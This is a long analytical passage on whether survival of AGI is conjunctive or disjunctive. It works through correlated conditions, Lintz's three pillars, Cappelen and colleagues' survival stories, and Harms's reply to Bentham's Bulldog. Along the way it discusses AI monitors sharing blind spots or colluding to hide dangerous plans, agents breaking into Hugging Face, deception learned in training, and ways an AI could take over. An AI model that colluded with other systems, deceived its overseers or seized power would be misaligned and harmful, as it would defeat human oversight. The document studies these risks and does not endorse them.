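Anthropic tries to keep its methods private, as its redactions to METR's study of acceleration showed. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The better a company keeps such secrets, the harder it is for outsiders to tell whether its managers are right to think their models are safe.

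One way to ease this conflict is to show the evidence to people who are neither competitors nor the public. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. Legislators could then judge the company's claims without revealing its methods to rivals, as long as nobody in Congress leaked them.

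## How much does correlation between the conditions raise the odds of survival?

In the 2022 post, Soares raised an objection to his own list. He had accused Carlsmith of the multiple-stage fallacy, and he imagined a reader accusing him of "the dual fallacy", which makes survival look improbable by multiplying many middling probabilities. If the conditions are correlated, multiplying their separate chances understates the chance of survival.

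He agreed that the conditions are correlated, especially because the world is "derpy". A civilisation that solves one of these problems has shown ability that should help it solve the others, so survival is more likely than the product of the separate chances. He also claimed that listing more problems could never push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's future competence. But he thought competence was very low and that a shock would probably not raise it. After the 2012 US elections, he had been cautiously optimistic that pressure among voters would improve both main parties. He wrote that he was right about the pressure, but that the 2016 elections were not what he had hoped for.

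### What the separate probabilities leave open

Even someone who knew the exact probability of every condition would know little about the chance of meeting them all. For n conditions with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the only guaranteed limits are

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ the smallest of p₁, …, pₙ.

The upper limit is the chance of the least likely condition, because the conditions cannot all be met more often than that one is. The lower limit is 1 minus the sum of the conditions' chances of failure, because the chance that at least one fails cannot exceed that sum.

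If three conditions are independent and each is 30% likely, the chance of meeting all three is 0.3³, or 2.7%. That chance rises to 30% if the conditions are always met or missed together, and falls to zero if they can't all be met.

If fifteen conditions each have a 90% chance of holding and are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 21%. Without independence, that chance could be anywhere from 0 to 90%. It can be zero because the fifteen 10% chances of failure add up to 150%, which is enough for at least one condition to fail in every possible future. So a reader could agree with an optimist about the probability of each condition on Soares's list and still expect ruin.

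### A model with one common cause

Suppose there is a 20% chance that humanity turns out to be competent at handling AGI. In that case, each of three conditions has a 90% chance of being met. Otherwise each has a 15% chance. Within each kind of world the conditions are independent. The overall chance of meeting any one of them is still 30%:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.30.

But the chance of meeting all three is

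0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.8 × 0.15³ ≈ 0.149,

or five and a half times the 2.7% that independence gives. Almost all of it comes from the competent worlds. An incompetent civilisation meets all three conditions by luck only about 0.3% of the time.

Going through the conditions one by one gives the same figure. The first has a 30% chance. If humanity meets it, the chance that humanity is competent rises from 20% to 60%, which makes the second condition 60% likely. If humanity meets that one too, the chance of competence rises to 90%, and the third condition becomes 82.5% likely. Multiplying 0.3 by 0.6 by 0.825 gives 14.9%. Someone who used 30% at every step would be ignoring the evidence of competence that each success provides, which is the mistake Yudkowsky suspected Silver of making with Trump.

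Failures are informative too. If humanity fails the first condition, the chance that it is competent drops from 20% to about 3%.

### Does competence put a floor under survival?

In this model, Soares's claim about adding problems would mean that survival is at least 20% likely, however long the list is. That is true only if a competent civilisation is almost certain to meet each condition. The table keeps the chance of competence at 20% and varies the number of conditions and the chance that a competent civilisation meets each one.

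| Number of conditions | 90% reliable | 99% reliable | 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.9% | 19.7% | 20.2% |
| 15 | 4.1% | 17.2% | 19.7% |
| 30 | 0.8% | 14.8% | 19.4% |
| 100 | under 0.001% | 7.3% | 18.1% |

With fifteen conditions, as on Soares's list, the chance of survival is only 4.1% if competence means 90% reliability on each condition. That is far below 20%, but still vastly higher than if the conditions were independent, since fifteen independent conditions at 30% each would all hold about once in 70 million times. At 99% reliability, the chance of survival stays fairly close to 20% with fifteen conditions, though it falls slowly as the list grows.

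There are two ways to defend what Soares wrote. One is to define a competent civilisation as one that would meet whatever conditions turn out to be necessary. The floor then holds by definition, but the chance that humanity is competent in this sense has to fall whenever someone discovers a new requirement. The other is to distinguish discovering a requirement from describing an old one in more detail. Splitting "the team keeps its secrets" into a condition about code and another about ideas should not change anyone's estimate of survival if the original estimate covered both. The second defence seems closer to his point, which was about *listing* problems.

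The model also shows how pessimistic about competence someone must be to agree with Soares. The following figures assume that missing any condition means ruin, and they leave out ways of avoiding the alignment problem altogether. If a competent civilisation is 99% reliable on each of fifteen conditions, ruin is over 90% likely only when the chance of competence is below about 12%. If it is 90% reliable, the chance of competence can be as high as 48%. Someone could therefore think humanity is about as likely as not to be competent and still agree with Soares, as long as they also think that even a competent civilisation would make mistakes fairly often and that every mistake would be fatal.

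### Competent at what?

Soares named one development that could defeat his whole argument, which was humanity rapidly becoming much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else. He thought many people implicitly assume this about the parts of the problem they know least. Technical researchers see that their own field is doing badly but assume the policy people have things under control, while the policy people assume the reverse. He compared this to "Gell-Mann amnesia", in which readers notice a newspaper's mistakes about their own subject but still trust it on other subjects.

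If he is right, an optimist should ask the people who work on each condition how that work is going. But their answers would not settle the matter, because people who spend every day on a problem may exaggerate how hard it is.

The case for low competence rests heavily on COVID, and here the strength of the common cause matters. Suppose someone begins with a 50% chance that humanity is competent, and thinks a competent civilisation would botch a pandemic 10% of the time and an incompetent one 85% of the time. After a botched pandemic, the chance of competence is

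(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.85) ≈ 0.11.

Adding an even chance that competence with AI is unrelated to competence with pandemics lowers the estimate only to about 30%.

It is therefore hard for a pessimist to rely fully on both humanity's response to COVID and the number of conditions for survival. If competence is general, COVID is strong evidence that it is low, but the conditions are then highly correlated, so having many of them adds little to the risk. If competence varies by field, humanity does have to succeed many separate times, but its record on pandemics is a poor guide to how it will do.

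Events up to late 2026 fit the second picture somewhat better. Concern about alignment has grown inside the leading companies, but no government has limited how powerful an AI system may be. A single cause would tend to move company concern and government limits in the same direction.

### Other things the conditions share

Carlsmith had suggested other common causes besides incompetence, but he saw little connection between how hard alignment is and either when AGI arrives or how well people respond. He seems right about that, but it is less clear that Soares's conditions are similarly unconnected, because most of them require *enough* of something. Whether a team has enough time depends on how much work alignment takes, even if that amount doesn't affect when AGI arrives. An easier problem also has fewer lethal difficulties to foresee, and managers may find real solutions easier to recognise.

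For example, suppose there is an even chance that alignment is easy. If it is, a team has a 90% chance of having enough time and a 90% chance of foreseeing every lethal problem. If it is hard, each chance is 10%. Each condition is 50% likely overall, but the chance of meeting both is

0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41,

compared with 25% if they were independent. Here the correlation has nothing to do with how sensible people are.

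The speed of progress is another common cause. If AGI takes longer, researchers can finish work that can't be done in parallel, governments can pass laws, and companies have more time to learn from their failures. Soares told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if AGI arrived after 2070, according to Bensinger's summary in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The speed of progress is also mostly unfavorable at present, because the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic makes several conditions harder to meet.

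Carlsmith's remaining suggestion, that Yudkowsky is right about things in general, differs from the others because it concerns how far to trust one group's reasoning, not a cause in the world. He proposed an alternative argument with two steps, in which a person estimates the chance of AGI by 2070 and then the chance that MIRI's staff are right about how likely doom is if it comes. This avoids the long list of conditions, though the second step is very hard to judge.

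Correlation also changes the minimum probability of survival, which then depends on the chance that MIRI's general picture is wrong. Suppose survival is 2% likely if that picture is right and 80% likely if it is wrong. If the two are equally likely, survival is 41% likely. Ruin is more than 90% likely only if MIRI has about a 90% chance of being right. Soares accepted the principle and said his remaining hope came from the chance that he was wrong about competence, the chance that the "whole model is way off-base", and a "teeny" chance that humanity meets all the conditions anyway.

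It is hard to be 90% confident in a theory about systems nobody has built yet. A commenter under the exchange with Carlsmith thought MIRI's main technical claims had a decent chance of being true, but could not understand how anyone could be more than 95% sure of them. Having many arguments for the theory helps less than it seems to. *A model based approach to AI existential risk*, which turns Carlsmith's six premises into an interactive model, warns against counting the arguments for a position, because they usually share many assumptions. If one of those assumptions is false, several arguments fail together. Participants in a workshop on the model thought Carlsmith's breakdown was biased towards optimism, but they did not think the right correction was to replace it with a pessimistic one in which survival is conjunctive.

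### When meeting one condition makes another harder

Correlation can also make survival less likely than the product of the conditions' probabilities. Suppose a company is equally likely to be very secretive or very open. Secrecy gives it an 80% chance of preventing leaks but only a 20% chance that someone notices a fatal flaw in its plan, and openness reverses these figures. Each condition is 50% likely overall, so if they were independent, the chance of meeting both would be 25%. The actual chance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, whichever policy the company chooses.

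Several of Soares's conditions conflict in this way, as Anthropic's redactions showed. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* points out that failures can more easily go unnoticed in closed environments than in a product with millions of users. On that view, keeping a powerful model inside the company can make warning signs harder to detect, even though it reduces the chance that outsiders copy or misuse the model.

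Caution can also backfire. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, describes a future in which an alarming accident leads humanity to attempt a ban on powerful AI. Research loses funding, and researchers stop learning how such systems work. The ban then fails, and a powerful AI emerges mostly by improving itself. People are now worse at overseeing it than if they had never attempted the ban. Grossi suggests something similar happened with nuclear power, where a loss of funding after the famous accidents slowed the development of safer reactors and left the world relying on older designs.

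The example depends on the ban stopping safety research too. A ban that exempted such research, or came with more funding for it, might not have this effect. Grossi also imagines that the AI would learn from the historical record that people had tried to prevent its existence, and would treat them as a threat. This is much more speculative, and an AI with goals that conflict with ours would have reasons to see us as a threat anyway.

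Competence probably makes these conflicts less severe. For example, a capable government could check a company's work without leaking its secrets. In a badly run world, each condition may be unlikely on its own and may also conflict with the others.

### When any one protection is enough

So far, survival has required every condition to hold. When safety needs only one of several protections to work, correlation lowers the odds instead of raising them. The same common-cause model illustrates both cases, with three conditions or protections that each have a 30% chance of success.

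| What survival requires | Independent | With the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| All three succeed | 2.7% | 14.9% |
| At least one succeeds | 65.7% | 50.9% |

The common cause concentrates the successes in the same futures. This helps when all three are needed at once, but when one is enough, the extra successes are redundant and more futures have none.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four layers of safety, any one of which would save humanity. AI might never become powerful enough to destroy us, humanity might ban the dangerous kind, the powerful systems might have harmless goals, or people might reliably detect and disable the ones that don't. If each layer has an independent 50% chance of failing, all four fail 6.25% of the time. Grossi argues that this is too optimistic, because the best way to oversee powerful AI will probably use other AI,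 and that works only if the other AI is aligned. If half of the possible methods of oversight depend on alignment in this way, oversight has only a 25% chance of working once alignment has failed. The chance of doom rises to

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 ≈ 0.094.

Counting a ban as another method of oversight brings the figure to 10.4%. These inputs are mostly guesses, but the change is in the right direction for any layers that fail for the same reasons.

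Engineers have long worried about this. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, considers two safety barriers that some common cause can defeat together. Let c be the probability of that cause, and let q₁ and q₂ be the barriers' independent chances of failing without it. Then

P(both fail) = c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂.

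If two independent barriers each have a 1% chance of failing, both fail once in 10,000 times. Adding a common cause that disables both, with a probability of only 0.1%, makes joint failure about eleven times as likely. Improving either barrier would then barely help, because nearly all of the danger comes from the shared weakness. Engineers reduce this shared weakness by giving the barriers different sensors, technologies or power supplies.

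### Alignment techniques that fail together

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies this reasoning to alignment. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they all fail under exactly the same circumstances, that chance is 10%, the same as with one technique alone.

To see which case is closer to reality, Dung and Mai compared seven techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them. The conditions include very rapid growth in AI abilities, deception learned early in training, collusion between AI systems, and good behaviour that does not carry over to new situations. Training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger system are among the cheapest and most practical techniques, and they have almost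 the same weaknesses. Dung and Mai judge that five of the seven conditions threaten all three.

They found combining debate with representation engineering more promising. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, and in representation engineering, researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Only one of the seven conditions, that a system may generalise dangerously from its alignment training, clearly threatens both. But nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice, or whether developers can combine it with the usual way of training large models.

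Dung and Mai judged that dangerous generalisation threatens six of the seven techniques. This shared weakness is very close to what Soares predicts in the sharp left turn. If he is right about it, having several techniques will protect people much less than their separate success rates suggest.

Dung and Mai describe their ratings as tentative judgements. They count a technique as vulnerable if a condition gives it a non-negligible chance of failing. Two techniques that share a weakness might still fail at different times, so the ratings can't be used to calculate a probability of joint failure. They can still help decide which research to fund, because a technique that fails independently of existing ones can reduce risk more than a more reliable technique that shares their failures. Suppose a developer already has a technique that fails 10% of the time. Adding a second technique with exactly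 the same failures leaves the risk at 10%, while adding one that fails 30% of the time, but independently, reduces it to 3%.

AI systems may share the mistakes of the AI systems they check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the one-third expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. A model grading a less accurate one tended to give it too high a mark, because it accepted the mistakes they shared.

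*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions, and cited a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because a real surprise makes everyone wrong in the same direction. Still, a rough calculation shows what is at stake. If two AI monitors each miss 10% of dangerous plans, independent monitors would both miss 1% of them. With a correlation of 0.77 between their misses, both would miss

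0.1² + 0.77 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.079,

or nearly 8%. With a correlation of 0.2, the figure is 2.8%.

Shared blind spots are less dangerous than collusion, in which a monitor notices the plan and helps to hide it, because adding more monitors would not help if they colluded. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* argues that current models mostly fail by misunderstanding a task or pursuing it in the wrong way, and do not secretly work towards an unrelated goal. If so, developers can catch more failures by adding monitors and giving them better instructions. The agents that worked together to attack Hugging Face make this less reassuring, although none of them was a monitor covering up for a system it was supposed to watch.

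## Must every condition be met, or can one success replace another?

Soares's list supports his pessimism only if humanity needs everything on it, and that assumption is probably the weakest part of his argument. If humanity could survive with any one condition unmet, its odds could be much better. For example, if three independent conditions each have a 30% chance of holding, there is about a 3% chance that all three hold but about a 22% chance that at least two do.

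| What survival requires | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| All three conditions | 2.7% |
| Any two | 21.6% |
| Any one | 65.7% |

The 21.6% consists of the 2.7% chance that all three hold and the 18.9% chance (3 × 0.3² × 0.7) that exactly two do.

Being able to miss a few conditions also matters when the list is longer. With fifteen independent conditions, as many as Soares named, each 80% likely, humanity's chance of survival is 3.5% if it needs all of them, 17% if it can miss one, 40% if it can miss up to two, and 65% if it can miss up to three. A reader could therefore accept a pessimist's probability for every condition and still think survival more likely than not.

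Carlsmith had already doubted that every item was necessary, and Soares partly conceded the point in his 2022 post. The remaining question is which successes could make up for which failures, and by how much.

### Three pillars and a hundred points

Alex Lintz proposed a model of such trade-offs in 2022, loosely inspired by a conversation with Soares. Lintz assumed that deploying an unaligned AGI would almost certainly kill everyone, and sorted what humanity needs into three "pillars".

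| Pillar | Strong success | Partial success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment | Someone solves the problem before anyone can deploy AGI, and every developer can use the solution | A talented group solves it months or years after the first developer could deploy, and can tell that the solution works | A solution would take decades longer |
| Deployment decisions | Everyone able to deploy AGI can tell real solutions from false ones, and waits for a real one | Leaders are fairly good at telling them apart and listen to their staff | At least one developer would deploy an unsafe system |
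| Coordination | Countries agree almost unanimously and strictly control computing power | Cooperation, or one developer's large lead, keeps the pressure to deploy low | Developers are under strong pressure to deploy unsafe systems |

Lintz suggested imagining that humanity needs 100 points. It could get 33, 33 and 34 from the three pillars, or 90 from one and 5 from each of the others. It needs some points from all three pillars, because even a cheap and simple alignment method is useless until the leading developers adopt it.

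Humanity's chance of survival is much higher if strength in one pillar can make up for weakness in another. Suppose each of the three pillars is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 60, and the scores are independent. Humanity survives about 9% of the time if every pillar has to supply a third of the points needed, and about 38% of the time if only the total matters.

One success can also lead to another. In Lintz's example, a foolproof way to read an AGI's mind earns 60 points for technical alignment. It also makes another 60 points for deployment decisions easy to get, since leaders could see whether a system was safe.

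The most extreme of Lintz's scenarios relies almost entirely on good decisions. The American and Chinese governments both come to see AGI as a threat to everyone's existence, and appoint leaders who can tell a real alignment solution from a false one. They never reach an agreement, and hardly anyone works on the right technical problem. Neither government releases its AGI, because each knows that doing so could destroy the world. After 50 years of stalemate, researchers learn to emulate human minds on computers, and the emulated minds solve alignment. The United States then deploys an aligned AGI. Lintz did not score the scenario, but deployment decisions might supply 80 points and the other two pillars 10 each.

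Somebody still solves alignment in this story. The governments' caution removes the deadline, so researchers no longer have to meet Soares's requirements of working quickly and doing much of their work before AGI exists. Some of his conditions are easier to replace than others, because enough time can make up for slow research, but humanity can do without a solution only if nobody ever deploys a dangerous system. The stalemate also has to last half a century. If there is a 2% chance each year that somebody breaks it, the chance that it lasts 50 years is only about 36%.

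A pessimist can accept all of this and still be pessimistic. As Lintz understood MIRI's view, each pillar is very hard in practice, though not terribly hard in principle, so humanity isn't on course to succeed strongly on one or to partially succeed enough on all three. Lintz also suspected that the model might fail under scrutiny because the pillars are so closely connected, and was unsure whether "50% success" on a pillar means anything.

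Sammy Martin commented that the model fits a sudden rise in AI abilities better than a gradual one. On Christiano's view, weaker systems would transform the world well before anyone could build one able to take it over. Humanity would still need its 100 points, but only by the time AI reached the level of ability needed to take over. The weaker systems would affect both the score and the deadline. They might help in the ways Christiano had described, or do damage that left people less able to respond. Lintz agreed that this danger level could be a useful addition to the model.

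Another commenter asked what would change if people could keep the first one or two generations of AGI under control without fully aligning them. Better cybersecurity, and the ability to detect and fight AI agents that seek power, would then help humanity survive too. The break-ins of 2026 look more like the commenter's scenario than Lintz's original assumption, because the developers regained control. But none of those agents was capable of taking over the world, so the incidents are weak evidence of what happens when an agent is capable of it.

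### Four stories in which humanity survives

Cappelen and colleagues treat survival as disjunctive. They start with an argument for doom that has two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. Each of their four layers of safety is a way for one of these premises to fail. Scientific barriers or a ban would keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, and harmless goals or reliable oversight would keep a powerful AI from destroying humanity.

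Although this framing sounds optimistic, they use it to challenge optimists. Any detailed story about how AI destroys humanity sounds speculative and is easy to dismiss for that reason, but explaining how humanity survives also requires speculation.

To estimate the risk, Cappelen and colleagues take the stories in order and ask how likely each is if the earlier ones have failed. They compare this to being stranded on a desert island that two companies might send a boat to. To work out your chance of rescue, you need to know how likely the second company is to send a boat if the first doesn't, because a storm that keeps the first boat in port may well keep the second there too.

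They work through the estimates of several imaginary people.

| | Scientific barriers | Ban | Harmless goals | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

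They conclude that a risk estimate below about 5% is hard to defend. To reach 5%, even someone who gives barriers and a ban a combined 80% chance of stopping dangerous AI must be at least 75% confident that humanity would survive if both failed.

The same arithmetic is just as demanding for Soares, and even the pessimist doesn't reach 90%. If the four stories are equally likely, each must have a chance below about 2.6% for destruction to be more than 90% likely, and a chance of about 53% to keep destruction below 5%. Both positions require confidence, and the pessimist must be confident that each of the four stories will fail.

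The comparison with Soares is rough, because Cappelen and colleagues look a few thousand years ahead and define survival more broadly. They count it as survival if AI systems take over the government but leave people a good deal of freedom in their own lives, whereas Soares counts any permanent loss of control as ruin.

Some of the stories are also harder to achieve than a single entry in a table suggests. An AI might have harmless goals without being kind, for example if it cared only about mathematics or left Earth to explore space. But if the first such AI flew away, the companies would build another that was more useful to them. Each new system would also have to turn out harmless.

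Oversight faces the same difficulty over time. If it has a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, humanity has only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years. Cappelen and colleagues expect the risk to rise and fall as new abilities appear before anyone has learned to control them, so even rare dangerous periods add up. A disjunctive list of ways to survive can therefore include some that are themselves conjunctive, as oversight is because it must succeed every year.

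Scientific barriers look less likely now than when Cappelen and colleagues wrote, given the acceleration that METR found. A barrier could still appear, but they point out that it would have to stop AI at a fairly low level to protect us. Millions of AI systems no smarter than people could be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and many weapons.

Leonard Dung objected that the list may leave out some survival stories, in which case the method gives only an upper limit on the risk. Hawthorne and his co-authors accepted this in principle but doubted that it makes much difference. They compared it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The friend might stay away for some other reason, but probably won't. The comparison favours their argument a little, because people know from experience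 why friends miss parties but have no such experience of civilisations dealing with superintelligence.

They did add a fifth story, in which aligned AI systems hold the misaligned ones in check. Suppose any superintelligent AI has a 50% chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity has a 50% chance of survival. If there are many and they bargain with one another, the aligned half might secure about half of the world's resources, and humanity would survive. But the systems might fight instead, or a single misaligned one might be able to kill everyone easily. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect one system to end up dominating the others anyway, because software is free to copy and small differences in intelligence grow as AI systems improve themselves.

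### Many routes to ruin, many barriers

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone into five pathways. States, other institutions, individuals or AI itself might kill on purpose, or the deaths might happen without anyone intending them. Critch and Tsimerman call it a tautology that survival requires preventing all five.

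This makes survival conjunctive, while Cappelen and colleagues make it disjunctive, and both are right. Humanity has to block every route to ruin, but any one of several barriers may be enough to block a particular route. If there are r routes with b barriers across each, and every barrier independently fails with probability f, then

P(survival) = (1 − fᵇ)ʳ.

If there are five routes to ruin and each barrier independently fails half the time, survival is 3% likely with one barrier per route, 51% with three and 85% with five. Soares treats nearly every route on his list as having only one barrier. His critics mostly accept that there are many routes, but think each has more than one barrier.

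The formula understates the risk if critics count the same barrier twice under different names, or if one weakness defeats several barriers together. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also warn that blocking a step on one pathway does not show that the overall risk is low, because other routes may remain open. For example, a company that prevents its own model from escaping has done nothing about a rival's model. A global ban on dangerous systems would block far more routes, but only for as long as it held.

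Counting the ways to fail proves little about how likely failure is. Growiec and Prettner argue that there is only one way to specify an AI's goals correctly and many ways to get them wrong. They invoke the "Anna Karenina principle", named after the opening of Tolstoy's novel, in which happy families are all alike but each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. A phone number also has one correct version and billions of wrong ones, yet most people dial correctly because they are aiming for the right one and can check it. The principle is worrying only if people cannot steer an AI's goals well or check the result. Soares believes they cannot, for reasons other than the number of ways to fail.

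### Five chances to escape

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog made a disjunctive argument against Soares and Yudkowsky in a review of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He listed five things, any one of which could prevent catastrophe, and gave each a probability assuming the others had failed.

| What might save humanity | Chance |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent AI agents | 10% |
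| Ordinary training makes them safe enough by default | 70% |
| Researchers solve alignment with better methods | 70% |
| A near miss frightens people into shutting dangerous AI down | 60% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% |

Catastrophe requires all five to fail, so its probability is

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026.

He considers 2.6% appallingly high, and adds about 8% for other ways in which AI could cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, such as misuse.

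Most of his optimism comes from the two chances to align AI. If both were certain to fail and his other figures stayed the same, catastrophe would be 29% likely. That is eleven times his estimate, but still less than a third of Soares's. To reach 90%, even someone who thinks nobody can align AI must also believe that people will almost certainly build superintelligence, that no near miss will stop them, and that the AI will win.

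### A reply from MIRI

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, accused the blogger Bentham's Bulldog of the multiple-stage fallacy in a reply titled *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, which was online by February 2026. Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the charge and said that his probabilities were conditional. Harms granted that reasoning in stages can be useful, but thought that calling a probability conditional does not make it conditional.

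His best evidence was the third step. There, the blogger expected researchers to solve alignment partly because developers can shape an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, rewarding the behaviour they want. But the third step applies only if ordinary training of this kind has already failed at the second, so using it again counts the same evidence twice.

Harms asked whether the two steps should be combined into one with a probability of 91%. The two 70% figures together imply that number, but it looks much bolder on its own. If someone considered the whole alignment problem at once and gave it a 70% chance of being solved, catastrophe would be 8.6% likely, more than three times the blogger's estimate.

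Harms also objected to the 60% estimate for a near miss, because it requires several things to go right. The AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each of these is 80% likely, the chance of all five is only 33%. For the combined chance to reach 60%, each would have to be about 90% likely.

The 80% came from an illustration in the blogger's own review, so Harms was using the blogger's arithmetic against him. But Harms's calculation has some of the faults he complains about. It gives every item the same middling probability and ignores that one can make another more likely, since people who have noticed a terrifying AI are more likely to unite against it. The calculation does show that an escape route can be conjunctive too. If the near-miss step is given a probability of 33% and alignment a single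 probability of 70%, catastrophe is about 15% likely.

Bentham's Bulldog told Harms that the smallest sufficient warning might be the first murder by an AI, or an AI running a long-lasting criminal enterprise. The break-ins of 2026 were less serious than that, so the lack of binding limits since then is only weak evidence against his 60% estimate. Harms expected governments to respond to a real disaster, such as an AI-made biological weapon, by closing civilian projects and spending heavily on their own. In that case, a warning would replace a race between companies with one between states.

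The blogger's list also leaves out some routes to ruin. Harms suggested that most superintelligent systems might be aligned while a single rogue one held humanity hostage with a weapon that could kill everyone. He also suggested that people might gradually lose control as they handed over more decisions to keep up with competitors. He mentioned misuse too, but the blogger had counted that separately.

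To show how middling guesses can drive a result, Harms used the same method to produce pessimism. Humanity must survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. A modest-sounding 99% for each year gives a

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

chance of ruin. The number comes almost entirely from cutting the century into a hundred pieces.

Harms misread "ordinary training" as meaning only training on human ratings, and spent much of his reply on the weaknesses of that technique. A commenter called 1a3orn pointed out that the blogger probably meant the usual alignment methods in general. Harms checked with the blogger and conceded the point. Those methods may still fail, but their success does not depend on human ratings alone.

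Harms's complaint about bans is fair. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a conditional title and calls for people to stop building superintelligence. If governments ban it in time, they will have followed the book's advice, so that outcome would not count against the book, though it would count against Soares's 2022 estimate, which was unconditional.

Harms would prefer only two steps: humanity might not build superintelligence, and if it does, things might turn out fine anyway. He thought anyone who puts the chance of doom below 5% if superintelligence arrives is overconfident or uninformed. The blogger's figures imply 2.9%. Counting alignment only once, at 70%, would raise the blogger's estimate above 5%, so double counting could explain this part of their disagreement. It could not explain the rest of the gap between the blogger's view and MIRI's, which comes mainly from how hard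 each side thinks alignment is.

### What the 2022 list left out

Bentham's Bulldog's last step is that an AI which escaped human control would go on to defeat humanity, a premise titotal found missing from Soares's post. If there is a 20% chance that such an AI would be unable to defeat humanity, the probability of ruin cannot exceed 80%, even if humanity fails at everything else, so this step alone would be enough to refute Soares's 90% figure.

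The blogger gave two reasons for doubt. An AI might need to run many experiments that it could not hide, and there may be no cheap technology that would kill everyone. He also argued that John von Neumann, perhaps the cleverest person who ever lived, could not have taken over the world, especially as a mind in a computer with no body.

Harms answered that an AI can copy itself, move around the world almost instantly and operate any machine it can reach, none of which von Neumann could do. Even without an exotic weapon, it could use armed robots, outcompete people economically, or persuade them to hand over power. By this point in the blogger's argument, people have failed to notice or stop the danger, so the AI may not need to hide its experiments.

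This is a good reply to the comparison with von Neumann. It shows several ways an AI might win, but not that its chance of winning is above 90%. Bensinger's answer to titotal tried to address this by saying that at least one early system would be strong enough, even if others failed. That helps only if the failures leave humanity no better prepared. Someone who thinks people would learn from the first few attempts has reason to give survival a larger chance.

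The post also says little about what would happen if AGI arrived much later than MIRI expected. Lintz thought 50 years until AGI would generally be better than 10, but that more countries and companies could probably build it by then, making coordination harder. Extra time can therefore make some of Soares's conditions easier to meet and others harder.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere complained that the post asserts more than it argues. This matters most for the claim that each condition is necessary. A careful team, a long lead and good secrecy would plausibly all help, but to show that any one of them is necessary, Soares would have to explain why humanity would be lost without it even if other things went well.

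A simple inequality allows a reader to check this one condition at a time:

P(survival) ≥ P(the condition fails) × P(survival, given that it fails).

For example, if there is an 80% chance that the leading developer's insights leak, and humanity would still have a 20% chance of surviving after such a leak, then survival is at least 16% likely, however unlikely humanity is to meet the other conditions on the list. To keep an estimate of survival low, a pessimist who is more certain that humanity will fail a condition must also be more certain that nothing could make up for that failure.

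Soares's requirement for time suits the test well because, in late 2026, nobody has a lead of several years and the rivals have so far done little to slow down together. If this continues until AGI arrives, that condition will have failed. Ruin would then be more than 90% likely only if better alignment methods, government intervention and all other substitutes together offered less than a 10% chance of survival.

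## Would halting AI development mean that fewer things must go right?

If no developer has enough time to align an AGI, humanity could still survive by not building one. Soares gave this option little weight in 2022. His list assumed that somebody would build AGI, and most of its conditions are about doing that well. MIRI now campaigns for an international halt, which would remove some of those conditions and postpone others, but would require far more from governments.

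### From using AGI to not building it

Bensinger took a step in this direction in 2023, after the philosopher David Chalmers asked for the case for ruin to be set out with explicit premises and a conclusion. Speaking only for himself, Bensinger argued roughly as follows.

1. Without a breakthrough in alignment, an AGI that understands its situation and does not value human survival will want to kill everyone if it can.
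2. Without such a breakthrough, the early AGIs will not value human survival.
3. Without a breakthrough in alignment or in global coordination, developers will soon make AGIs strong enough to kill everyone.
4. If breakthroughs are very unlikely to come in time, these three claims make ruin very likely.
5. It is very likely that there will be "no alignment breakthroughs or global coordination breakthroughs" in time.

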